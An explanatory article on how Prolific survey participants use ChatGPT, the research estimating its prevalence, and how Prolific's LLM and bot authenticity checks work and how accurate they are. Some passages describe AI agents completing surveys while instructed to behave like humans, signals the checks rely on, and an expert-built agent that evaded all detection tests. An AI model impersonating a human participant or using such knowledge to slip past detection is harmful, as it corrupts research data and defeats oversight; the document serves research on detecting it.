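# Prolific participants' use of ChatGPT and the company's authenticity checks

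## How a Prolific study works and where ChatGPT enters it

Prolific is a London company that recruits people to take part in online studies for pay. Behavioural scientists use it to find participants for surveys and experiments, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to collect human writing and judgements for their systems. Both kinds of customer expect the answers to come from people. Since late 2022 this has been harder to assume, because a participant can paste a question into ChatGPT and submit its answer. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from text to write answers to prompts. Researchers have tried since 2023 to measure how often participants submit such answers, and Prolific has built automated checks to flag them.

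Ekaterina Damer and Phelim Bradley launched Prolific in April 2014, while they were finishing doctorates. According to Oxford University Innovation (2017), they were frustrated by how hard it was to get good data, and social scientists were early users of the service. By July 2023 the company had about 120,000 participants and was moving into AI, according to Times Higher Education's *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research* (2023). In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared a survey sample from July 2026 with Prolific's active pool, which had 101,954 people in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada, or about 168,000 across the three countries. Prolific advertises more than 200,000 active participants across at least 38 countries and a new study every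 two minutes.

### From eligibility to payment

A researcher usually builds the questionnaire in separate survey software, such as Qualtrics, and uses Prolific to find and pay the people who fill it in. The researcher sets the number of places, an estimated completion time, a reward and eligibility criteria, such as country, age range or first language. An eligible participant reserves a place and answers the questionnaire. The survey software then sends the participant back to Prolific with a completion code, as Prolific's *Reviewing submissions and rewards* explains, and the submission (one participant's completed attempt at one study) awaits review.

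The researcher then approves or rejects the submission. Approval triggers payment, and the researcher cannot undo it. If the researcher does nothing for 21 days, Prolific approves the submission automatically. Participants who leave early or run out of time normally get nothing, and their places reopen for others. Rejected participants also go unpaid, and Prolific penalizes them and removes those who collect too many rejections. For that reason, the company asks researchers to keep rejections to a minimum and to approve anyone who completed the study and provided data, unless specific grounds for rejection apply.

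Prolific cannot see the answers that participants give, although it knows their records across many studies. Researchers can see the answers, but they often encounter a given participant only once.

Participants earn a fixed reward for each submission. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. This rate is the reward divided by the researcher's estimate of how long the study takes. At the recommended dollar rate, a study estimated at ten minutes pays $2 to everyone who completes it, so someone who finishes in five minutes earns $24 an hour instead of $12.

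### Where a chatbot can supply the answer

Suppose a study of local government asks, "What one change would most improve life in your neighbourhood, and why?" This calls for a free-text answer, which participants write in their own words. A participant who would rather not think about it can copy the question into ChatGPT and paste its fluent paragraph about bus services and green space into the box. The next question asks, "How much do you trust your local council, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)?" This calls for a bounded answer, such as a choice, a rating or a number, from a range the researcher fixed in advance. ChatGPT can supply this one too. If the participant tells it to reply as a resident of a mid-sized town, it might return a 5, which the participant then selects.

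Researchers may be able to detect a paragraph pasted from ChatGPT by its style, or by the paste itself if the survey software records pasting, but an answer of 5 looks the same in the data whether the participant or ChatGPT chose it.

Because the reward is fixed, participants who finish faster earn more per hour, and free-text questions take up most of their time. It is less clear whether a chatbot saves time. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on Prolific and a rival platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, about drones and privacy. The participants they suspected of using an LLM took a median of about ten minutes, against about six for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and nearly all the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the result does not establish that ChatGPT slows people down. But copying, prompting and pasting also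 take time, and some participants may use a chatbot to save effort rather than to finish faster.

### The default rule and the reasons participants give

Prolific participants may not use AI tools unless the researcher specifically asks them to. Prolific's help page *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude among the tools covered, and the *Submission Guidelines* repeat the rule. Researchers who want participants to use AI must say so in the study description or consent form, so participants may not use it if neither mentions it. The help page makes no exception for translation or correcting grammar.

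Participants can legitimately use ChatGPT in some studies. An experiment on how people work with chatbots requires participants to use one, and an AI developer may pay people to talk to a model and rate its replies. Whether a trace of ChatGPT in a submission shows a breach therefore depends on the study's instructions.

Participants who use chatbots tend to describe using them for help with wording. Schirra, Volkov and Bentley interviewed 17 people who take part in online research for their 2025 paper, *It's Something to Polish Your Own Thoughts, Rather than Create Thoughts for You*. According to Xu and Malkin's summary, the interviewees used LLMs to polish responses rather than to create them. Simone Zhang of New York University and two colleagues surveyed around 800 Prolific participants. Those who used LLMs mainly wanted help expressing their thoughts, while those who avoided them spoke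 of authenticity and cheating, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Two in five respondents had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours.

Both studies rely on self-reports of conduct that the platform forbids by default, and it is more comfortable to admit to polishing an answer than to generating one. Seventeen interviews can show that some participants use ChatGPT to polish their writing, but not how common that motive is. The motive is still believable, particularly for someone answering in a second language. But this is little reassurance to researchers, who receive only the finished text and, as Xu and Malkin point out, cannot tell a polished answer from a generated one.

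### The first estimate, from another platform

The first widely cited estimate of LLM use among online workers was published in June 2023 and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace than Prolific for small paid online tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated a task from a 2019 study in which workers summarized the abstract of a medical research paper. This time, workers were paid $1 for a summary of about 100 words. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. The researchers had chosen the task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for an LLM, so a high rate of LLM use was likely.

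Ready-made detectors did poorly on this material. GPTZero, for example, caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier. They used the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study, which predates ChatGPT, as examples of human writing. ChatGPT wrote another 320 summaries from the instructions given to the workers, and these served as examples of machine writing. The classifier was right 99% of the time on texts held back from training.

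The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being synthetic, so the estimate depended on the cut-off. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 21 of 46, or 46%. Counting only those above 98% gave 15, or 33%. The much-repeated "33–46% of crowd workers" comes from these two cut-offs. The uncertainty from having so few summaries is wider than that range. The 95% confidence intervals run from 20% to 45% at the 98% cut-off and from 31% to 61% at the 50% cut-off.

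Veselovsky and colleagues also logged keystrokes, which they could use to check the classifier's results. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but pasting alone is weak evidence of ChatGPT use, since many had pasted chunks of the abstract they were summarizing. Stronger evidence came from 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no text with the abstract. The classifier, at its strict setting, labelled 10 of them synthetic. It labelled all five of the entirely typed summaries human, which is encouraging, though five texts are a weak test of how often a detector mislabels human writing.

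The study remains good evidence that some crowd workers started using ChatGPT within months of its release. It has little value as an estimate for Prolific because it covers a few dozen people on Mechanical Turk doing one task well suited to LLMs. When Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on both platforms in 2025, they flagged far more people on Mechanical Turk.

### "LLM pollution" and the 45% figure

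A later figure from Prolific itself, nearly as high as the top of that range, appears in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "LLM pollution" for any involvement of LLMs in online tasks that are supposed to measure human responses, and it distinguishes three forms.

In *partial LLM mediation*, a person takes the study but uses an LLM for some of it, perhaps to translate a question, improve the wording of an answer or work out which choice pays best. In *full LLM delegation*, the person hands the entire study to software that can operate a web browser. In *LLM spillover*, people behave differently because they expect to encounter an LLM or have grown used to them, even if no LLM is involved in the study. A player in an economic game who suspects that the other player is a chatbot may cooperate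 less. Months of reading chatbot prose may change how someone writes, or lead them to avoid phrases that now sound artificial. As chatbot use spreads, participants may also come to think it acceptable in studies. Spillover complicates any remedy because stern warnings about AI can make participants suspect its presence and change their behaviour.

Rilla and colleagues report that their lab repeatedly saw "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". Some cases were beyond doubt, such as an answer containing the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But according to their description of a Prolific pilot study later in the paper, 45% is the share of participants who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the resulting answers were obviously machine-written, but they do not report how many.

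Xu and Malkin therefore read the figure as an upper bound that cannot confirm LLM use, and their data support this reading. Nearly a third of the responses in their surveys, excluding the version that disabled copying and pasting, contained at least one copy or paste, and they judged a single such event to be weak evidence of LLM use. People also copy an unfamiliar term to look it up, or draft an answer in another program. The figure is an upper bound only for chatbot use that involves copying or pasting. It does not count participants who retype an answer from a phone or read a rating off a second screen.

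For the main study, the Berlin group blocked copying and pasting, added two kinds of bot test and hid an instruction in white text that only software would normally read. This time 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% gave the word "hazelnut", which showed they had picked up the hidden text. Several things had changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any single measure, and a few people who passed every test still submitted identical nonsense. Rilla and colleagues rightly present the episode as an illustration rather than a measurement of prevalence.

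### AI assistance and AI agents

The first two forms of pollution correspond to the distinction between *AI assistance* and *AI agents*. AI assistance means that a human participant uses a chatbot to produce some or all of the answers in a submission. An AI agent is LLM-driven software that completes a whole study with no person answering. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* makes the same distinction, using "AI-assisted participation" only for real people who use AI to generate content.

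A participant who uses ChatGPT for assistance opens the study, reads at least some of it and decides which questions to give to ChatGPT. An agent such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can click through the consent form, fill in the ratings and write the free-text answers. Its owner may step in only when the agent meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. Rilla and colleagues treat assistance and full automation as ends of a continuum, but they note that one person can run agents on several studies at once. Assisted and automated responses also leave different traces, and Prolific offers a separate check for each, as Haycraft Mee explains in *Introducing authenticity checks* (2026).

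It is harder to say how little help from AI counts as AI use, and researchers draw the line differently. Sehgal and colleagues count a submission, including ratings and choices, when ChatGPT's output answered a question or materially contributed to a response, whether or not the study allowed it. They exclude cases where ChatGPT only edited or translated an answer whose substance came from the participant. Xu and Malkin count any open-ended answer written with an LLM's help, including editing, but don't count bounded answers such as ratings. A participant who has ChatGPT correct the grammar of their own paragraph is therefore an AI user for Xu and Malkin but not for Sehgal and colleagues. A participant who takes only a rating from ChatGPT is an AI user only for Sehgal and colleagues. Both participants have broken Prolific's rule unless the researcher had asked for AI.

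## How often participants use ChatGPT, and what reduces it

Estimates of AI assistance on Prolific range from 1% to about 35%. The lowest comes from participants' own ChatGPT histories, and the highest from a classifier applied to one writing task. The estimate from a survey that logged copying and pasting was 8%. Much of the gap comes from differences in the tasks researchers chose and in what they counted.

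### Classifying the text

Soon after their 2023 Mechanical Turk study, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated its summarizing task on Prolific for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), whose co-authors included Prolific employees. On 3 July 2023, they asked Prolific workers to summarize a medical abstract and told them nothing about LLMs. They again trained a classifier on human summaries from 2019 and on LLM-written ones, this time from two OpenAI models, then ran it on the workers' summaries.

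It gave 33.3% of them a probability above 50% of being synthetic (95% confidence interval 25.9% to 40.1%). The number of workers is 161 in the 2025 journal version and 168 in the 2023 version, but the percentages are the same in both, and 33.3% is exactly 56 of 168.

A raw count like this carries the classifier's mistakes with it. Some human summaries get flagged, at a rate called the false-positive rate, and some synthetic ones slip through. The share of synthetic texts that do get flagged is the classifier's sensitivity. If both rates are known, the true share follows from the flagged share:

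true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a classifier flags 1% of human texts and 95% of synthetic ones, a flagged share of 33.3% implies a true synthetic share of (33.3 − 1) ÷ (95 − 1), or 34.4%. Veselovsky and colleagues got 35.4% using the error rates they estimated for their own classifier. A third method, which averages the classifier's probabilities after adjusting them to match its actual accuracy, gave 35.2%. The correction is small here because synthetic summaries were common. If only 1% of texts were synthetic, a 1% false-positive rate would roughly double the raw count.

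The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated those rates on the 2019 summaries and on unedited model output from two prompts, neither of which resembles a ChatGPT summary that a worker has half rewritten. But other evidence supports their estimate. The classifier had no information about copying and pasting, yet it labelled as synthetic 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text and 9% of the others. GPTZero's estimate of the share was 28.5%. A share near 30% is therefore believable for this task in mid-2023, but the task is again one that suits an LLM, so the figure is weak evidence of how often participants use ChatGPT on a page of rating scales.

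### Logging copies and pastes

Xu and Malkin wanted to measure LLM use in a more ordinary questionnaire. Their drone survey took about five minutes and mixed multiple-choice with free-text questions. They flagged participants who admitted using an LLM, and those who copied at least ten consecutive words from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who pasted outside text at least once per free-text question, which catches people who send ChatGPT a screenshot.

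These rules flagged four of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk, with the same entry requirements on both platforms. The Mechanical Turk figure is a poor guide to Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have been working together.

The 8% figure is imprecise because it comes from four cases in 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%. In a ten-minute version of the survey, also on Prolific, one participant in 50 was flagged. This doesn't support the idea that longer surveys make people more likely to use chatbots, at least at these lengths.

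Xu and Malkin also had no independent record of who had used an LLM. They developed their rules by inspecting the same responses they then counted. All 150 of their Prolific participants denied using an LLM, including those the rules flagged. As with any count of copying and pasting, the rules may have flagged some people wrongly and missed others.

### Matching chat histories to submissions

Sehgal and colleagues measured the behaviour more directly by reading workers' chats. They recontacted 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study in early 2026, and asked them to upload their records of past Prolific submissions as well. Of the 425 who did, 408 had submissions from the period their chat history covered. Together they had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

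Sehgal and colleagues used the start and finish times in each Prolific record to check whether the worker had messaged ChatGPT during the study. Workers had done so in 12,564 submissions (1.76%), but many of their messages had nothing to do with the study. The researchers therefore used another LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer part of the study, based on each exchange and the study's title. It classified 7,100 submissions as AI-assisted, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%).

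Participants usually used ChatGPT only briefly. Two in five of the affected submissions involved a single exchange with it. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time the participant spent on the study, which suggests that they consulted ChatGPT about particular questions and answered the others themselves.

The lead author checked the model's labels by hand on 100 of the overlapping submissions and agreed with 88 of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.76, which is good but leaves room for error. Labelling errors can't raise the estimate far, because the rate would be 1.76% even if every overlapping chat had been about the study.

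A bigger worry is that Sehgal and colleagues did not collect workers' histories from other chatbots or AI services, such as Gemini or Claude, which 76.5% of the 408 workers used more than once a month. If these workers used the other services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the rate would be a little under 1.8%. However, the sample contains only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably get more help from ChatGPT than the average Prolific worker does. The missing histories may make the measured rate too low, while the choice of sample may make it too high, and Sehgal and colleagues say that the net effect is uncertain.

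Selection could also affect the results. Only 767 of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier study completed it and donated a ChatGPT history, and people who routinely paste survey questions into ChatGPT have a reason not to share theirs. When they donated, participants did not know that their chats would be linked to Prolific records. The later invitation did not mention the link either, although the consent form allowed for connecting responses to earlier research records. Donors who then uploaded their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not. This suggests little selection at the upload stage, but it can't show whether the heaviest users had already dropped out before donating a history.

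Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable change in the rate of ChatGPT assistance over more than three years, which is surprising because ChatGPT became far more capable in that time. Assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid studies and among heavier ChatGPT users. The data cover only ChatGPT, so total assistance could have risen if participants gradually moved their study questions to rival chatbots.

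### What workers admit

Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 without screening them for AI use. They asked 504 of the workers directly whether the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study" was true, and 11.3% said yes.

People may hide conduct that the platform forbids, so the other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, in which respondents see several statements and report only how many are true, not which ones. One list contained three harmless statements about starting a study without submitting it, joining a study at a scheduled time, and making choices about money. Some respondents, chosen at random, saw the same list with the statement about AI added. If the three-statement group reported an average of 1.10 true statements and the four-statement group 1.24, the added statement would be true of about 14% of people,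 but no individual would have revealed whether it was true of them. Each respondent answered two lists, one of which included the AI statement, and the researchers averaged the estimates from the two.

The result was 14.2% (confidence interval 9.7% to 18.7%). The difference from the direct question's result was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that anonymity made people more forthcoming.

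Both figures look low compared with the chat histories, in which 68.4% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT for assistance at least once. In a follow-up to the survey, about 63% of respondents said they used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, at least 43% of all workers would have done so, about three times what the list experiment found. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so they had many chances to use it. But forgetting probably also contributes to the gap, because a list experiment protects people from embarrassment but doesn't help them remember one question they put to ChatGPT two years ago.

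### Why the figures differ, and who accounts for them

Veselovsky and colleagues measured the share of summaries in one demanding writing task, while Xu and Malkin measured the share of people flagged in one short survey. The 1% is a share of all the submissions that 408 people made across every kind of study they took, and it excludes cases where ChatGPT only polished the worker's own answer.

These figures can all be roughly right if AI assistance is much more common in some tasks than in others. Suppose that 2% of submissions on Prolific were writing tasks like the abstract summaries, and that 35% of those and 0.3% of all other submissions involved AI assistance. The overall rate would be 1%. Those shares are invented, but they show why a researcher planning a study should look at the estimate for the most similar task. At the overall rate, 200 submissions would include about two with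 AI assistance, but a study that asks 200 people for a 100-word summary could include dozens.

Workers' use also varied widely around the average. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the 408 workers, made 64.1% of the 7,100 assisted submissions, an average of about 217 each. The other 387 averaged fewer than seven each, and 129 of them made none.

Even the heaviest users seem to have answered most studies without ChatGPT. Removing them lowers the overall rate from 1.00% to 0.40%, which implies that they made roughly 12% of all submissions. On that basis, they used ChatGPT in about one in 18 of their submissions. A researcher who recruits one of them for a single study will usually receive an unassisted submission, so one clean result is weak evidence that a worker doesn't use ChatGPT. Prolific has each worker's record and is better placed to notice the heavy users. Sehgal and colleagues therefore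 recommend that platforms combine quality signals across studies as well as checking individual answers.

### Requests and hurdles

The best evidence on prevention comes from the second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, also in July 2023. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summarizing task. Each version had an indirect request, a direct request or no request, combined with one of two hurdles or none. In the indirect request, the researchers said they wanted the best human answers possible and asked workers to use their own words. In the direct request, they told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that "we will be monitoring to see if you use those tools". The hurdles were showing the abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy its text, and disabling copying and pasting on the page.

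The classifier put LLM use in the nine groups at these levels:

| | No hurdle | Abstract as image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either hurdle cut the estimate by just over two-fifths. Averaged across the table, the image lowered it by about eight percentage points, the copy-paste block by seven and the direct request by six. These three effects were statistically significant, but the indirect request's two-point reduction could easily be chance. Each group had only about 80 people, so the figure in any single cell is uncertain. Three weeks earlier, the same task with no restrictions had given 35.2% by the same counting method, and the gap between that and 27.6% is as large as the effect of any one measure.

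Hurdles may work by removing the time saved by using a chatbot. Workers who admitted using an LLM finished 21.9% faster than the others overall, but the difference was not statistically significant where a hurdle was in place. The image hurdle is probably much less effective now, because ChatGPT became able to read images in September 2023, two months after the experiment, and a worker can give it a screenshot.

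The measures also had drawbacks. Summaries written under the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, perhaps because workers became wary of borrowing phrases from the original. Blocking copy-paste removes one of the best traces of LLM use, so researchers who do it are less likely to spot the people who get around the block.

Xu and Malkin tried a gentler request on Prolific. An opening page explained that they needed the real opinions of real people, and asked participants to agree to complete the survey without AI. None of the 50 people in this group was flagged, compared with four of 50 without the request. This is encouraging but could be luck. The reported p-value of .970 is heavily corrected for the number of tests they ran. Without the correction, it would be about .12, which is still too high to rule out chance, and seeing no cases in 50 is compatible with a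 true rate of up to 7%.

Xu and Malkin tested a copy-paste block only on Mechanical Turk, where it worked poorly. Of 51 participants, 29.4% gave junk answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% of responses had no keystroke records, which suggests that those participants had switched off the script that enforced the block. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used an LLM. They advise researchers to leave copying and pasting enabled for now, although they expect a block to work better on other platforms. The 2023 experiment supports that expectation for Prolific.

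### Prolific's figures for reminders

Prolific's help page for researchers recommends explicit instructions against AI, and cites Veselovsky and colleagues for a fall in AI use "from 10.9% to 7.1%". Both figures are in the paper, for workers who faced no hurdle and received either no request or a direct request not to use AI, but they come from the most conservative of its three measures. That measure counts only workers who finished faster than a person could plausibly read and type, or whose pasted text contained extra blank lines that ChatGPT's website adds. If the groups were of equal size, the figures represent about nine people and six, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

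For the same two groups, ChatGPT use fell from 27.6% to 24.0% according to the classifier, and from 15.8% to 3.0% according to self-reports. The relative reduction is 13%, 35% or 81%, depending on the measure. Self-reports are the least trustworthy measure, because workers who have just read a warning about monitoring have a reason to deny using ChatGPT. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the conservative measure admitted using it. Prolific's suggested wording for researchers leaves out the warning about monitoring, so that wording may have a different effect.

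The help page also says that disabling copy-paste and showing text as an image together "nearly halved LLM use". Veselovsky and colleagues did not test those two measures together. They found the near-halving when they combined a direct request not to use LLMs with one of the measures at a time.

Prolific's larger claim is that clear reminders in the question itself reduced AI use by 61%. Haycraft Mee attributes the figure to internal tests and gives no sample size, task or measure. A reminder beside the question might well work better than one at the start of a study. But the 61% means little unless we know how AI use was measured, because a single comparison can yield anything from 13% to 81% depending on the measure.

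A trial listed on the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists describe randomized experiments in advance, may provide better evidence. The researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 Prolific participants in the United States and to vary their base pay, bonuses, the tools that discourage AI use and the sanctions for using it. The tasks include summaries, data labelling, probability problems and questions about attitudes. The trial could therefore show whether measures that work on a long writing task also work on the shorter questions that make up most surveys.

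## How the authenticity checks work and how accurate they are

Prolific launched its LLM check in May 2025 to flag AI assistance on free-text questions. In February 2026 it added a bot check, which flags AI agents and scripts on questions of any type. Both checks analyse how a participant behaves while answering, not the wording of the answers. They cost nothing extra, and researchers generally decide for each study whether to use them.

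### One submission, from opt-in to decision

Suppose the researcher running the local-government study built it in Qualtrics and wants both checks. According to Prolific's *How to add authenticity checks to your Qualtrics study*, the researcher ticks a box for each check and pastes a script into the questionnaire's header. Prolific must detect the script before the researcher can publish the study. Each participant arrives with a session number, which Prolific uses to match behaviour to the right submission.

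If a participant copies the question about improving the neighbourhood into ChatGPT in another browser tab and pastes the reply into the answer box, the script sends a record of these actions to Prolific's model. The LLM check uses about 15 kinds of behaviour, including pasting, tab-switching and typing speed, but Prolific has not published the full list. Prolific advises researchers against building their own checks on typing speed or screen focus, because these signals alone wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes.

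According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the bot check combines more than 20 signals, such as mouse movements, clicks, pacing and signs of an automated browser. A participant who uses ChatGPT is still a person and behaves like one, so the bot check should not flag them.

The researcher then sees two results beside the submission, one for each check. Each result is High, Mixed or Low authenticity, or blank if the check could not return one. According to an older Prolific help page, *What is an authenticity check?*, Low on the LLM check means that all the free-text answers looked suspicious, and Mixed means that some did. This study has only one free-text question, so one flagged answer is enough for a Low.

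Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* advises researchers to reject a submission rated Low after a brief manual review and to judge Mixed ones case by case. According to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, researchers who are still unsure can ask the support team. If they have only a suspicion, Prolific recommends paying the participant and leaving the answers out of the analysis. Rereading the answers may not help them much, since human raters did only slightly better than chance at spotting LLM-written text in a study by Fiedler and Döpke, cited by Xu and Malkin.

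Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* lists the studies for which the checks are unsuitable. The LLM check is unsuitable for studies with no free-text questions or only very short answers, which give the model little behaviour to analyse. It is also unsuitable if participants must use AI, look up information, summarize or refer to external sources, or use other tools outside the study, because pasting and switching tabs are then part of the task. The bot check is unsuitable for studies that require AI tools, a virtual machine, accessibility tools or a particular device, such as a tablet. Prolific acknowledges that using accessibility tools in a study that doesn't require them can produce a Mixed result.

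### What a flag means for the participant

Prolific warns participants when it flags a submission, according to its participant help page, also called *What are authenticity checks?* After repeated flags, it may stop them from taking studies until a timer runs out, and its support team cannot shorten the wait. Prolific says it always does a thorough manual review before putting an account on hold over these flags.

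After a rejection, the participant can message the researcher to ask for a review, then use Prolific's dispute process if they can't agree. According to *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection* (Banks, 2025), one rejection over an authenticity check does not normally put an account on hold unless the participant already has too high a share of rejections.

Prolific tells participants that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions, so honest people have "very little to worry about". That is fair for any single study, but at that rate someone who honestly completes 500 submissions with the check switched on would get three false flags on average. The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. A participant who drafts every answer in a notes app will paste every time, and could end up with a restriction that support staff can't lift.

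### What the LLM check's figures imply

Prolific reports 98.7% precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly AI) and a 0.6% false-positive rate for the LLM check, both from internal tests. In its announcements, the company gives no sample size and doesn't explain how it knew which answers came from AI.

Precision depends on how common AI use is among the cases tested:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

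The two published figures, 98.7% precision and a 0.6% false positive rate, imply that AI wrote at least 31% of the answers in the test set. Suppose the set had 1,000 answers, 313 from AI and 687 from people. If the check flagged all 313 AI answers and 0.6% of the human ones, or about four, then 313 of 317 flags were right, which is 98.7%. With fewer AI answers and the same four or so mistakes, precision would have been below 98.7%. If the check missed some AI answers, the set must have contained more than 313 of them.

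This design is sensible because testing a detector requires many AI-written answers, but the resulting precision applies only where AI use is equally common. If 1% of 10,000 submissions involve AI assistance, the overall rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the check can correctly flag at most 100. If it also flags 0.6% of the other 9,900, it adds about 59 false flags, so at most 100 of 159 flags, or 63%, are correct. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) uses keystrokes to estimate that the rate of AI use is roughly 9%, which would raise the maximum to 94%.

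| Cases that involve AI | Precision if the check catches every AI case | Precision if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 46% |
| 9% | 94% | 89% |
| 31% | 98.7% | 97% |

The 1% row probably understates how often flags are right in studies that use the LLM check. Sehgal and colleagues' figure includes studies with no free-text questions, and 57.5% of the AI-assisted submissions involved free-form answers. If, say, a quarter of all submissions contained a free-text question, participants would have used AI on free-text questions in about 2.3% of those submissions, and up to 80% of flags would be right. Prevalence would be higher if it included participants who only had ChatGPT polish their own words. But a reminder that reduces AI use leaves fewer true cases, so a larger share of flags will be wrong.

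These calculations also assume that the 0.6% from Prolific's tests applies to ordinary studies, which may not be true. To collect known cases for training a detector, Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot in which they randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use an LLM or not. They found that online participants often browsed other websites during a survey, which the students had not done. If the people in Prolific's tests also didn't browse other sites, innocent tab-switching could push the rate of false flags in real studies above 0.6%.

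It is also unclear whether the 0.6% refers to submissions or responses. Prolific's participant page applies it to submissions, but the older help page applies it to responses. If it applies to each answer and errors are independent, an honest participant who answers four free-text questions has a 2.4% chance of at least one false flag. Most of those cases would show up as Mixed, which is a good reason not to treat Mixed as evidence of cheating.

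Prolific does not appear to have published the LLM check's sensitivity, so researchers can't tell how much AI assistance it misses. Its staff have made this less clear. Banks calls the check's 98.7% precision an "accuracy rate", though accuracy would also count the AI answers that the check missed. In *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (2025), Denison takes the same figure to mean that Prolific can reliably catch participants who use AI when they sign up. High precision doesn't show that, because a check that caught only one in ten AI answers could still have produced both published figures if AI had written 82% of the test set.

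Independent research gives the general approach some support. Xu and Malkin concluded that copying and pasting are relatively reliable signs of LLM use, although they had no certain record of who had used one and did not test Prolific's tool. A participant who reads ChatGPT's answer on a phone and retypes it produces no paste or tab switch, so only something like an unusual typing rhythm could reveal what they did.

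### The bot check's perfect score

Prolific has published much more about its test of the bot check. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a Qualtrics survey that included the check and six rival methods. Gordon recruited 125 people from the participants with the highest approval ratings, and had each of five AI agents complete the survey 25 times. Four were commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Google. Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. All five received the same prompt, which included an instruction to behave like a human.

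| Method | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Questions that AI can answer but people usually can't | 47% | 31% |

Mouse tracking did well because people averaged 85 mouse movements a page, while most agents made six to ten. Attention checks did badly because agents are good at following simple instructions, such as "select 'strongly agree'".

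The check made no errors on 125 agent runs and 125 people, but a sample this small rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates and false-flag rates above about 2.4%. A check that missed 2.4% of agent runs would still catch all 125 about 5% of the time (0.976^125 ≈ 0.05). For any one agent, with 25 runs, the limit on the miss rate is about 11%. (Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives the number of human surveys as 124, which makes no practical difference.)

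Even these limits apply only to the agents that Gordon tested. Repeated runs of one agent with one prompt are likely to resemble each other, so 125 runs of five agents provide much less evidence about agents in general than runs of 125 different agents would. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that automation tools may learn to imitate the human behaviour that such checks rely on.

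In an independent experiment for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could get past their own detection tests. The tests always caught the six agents built by experts who had not seen the survey, but never caught a seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. Prolific keeps the details of its bot check secret to make evasion harder. This result supports that policy, but the secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to verify the check.

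Prolific has since run the bot check on more than a million submissions and flagged 0.04% of them, or about 400 per million, according to Haycraft Mee. This is strong evidence that false alarms are rare, because even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.04%. It does not show that the flags are right "100% of the time", the figure the company gives for its tests. If the check wrongly flagged one genuine submission in 10,000, about 100 of those 400 flags would be mistakes, and a test on 125 people would almost certainly not have revealed this. The count also leaves out any agents that the check failed to flag.

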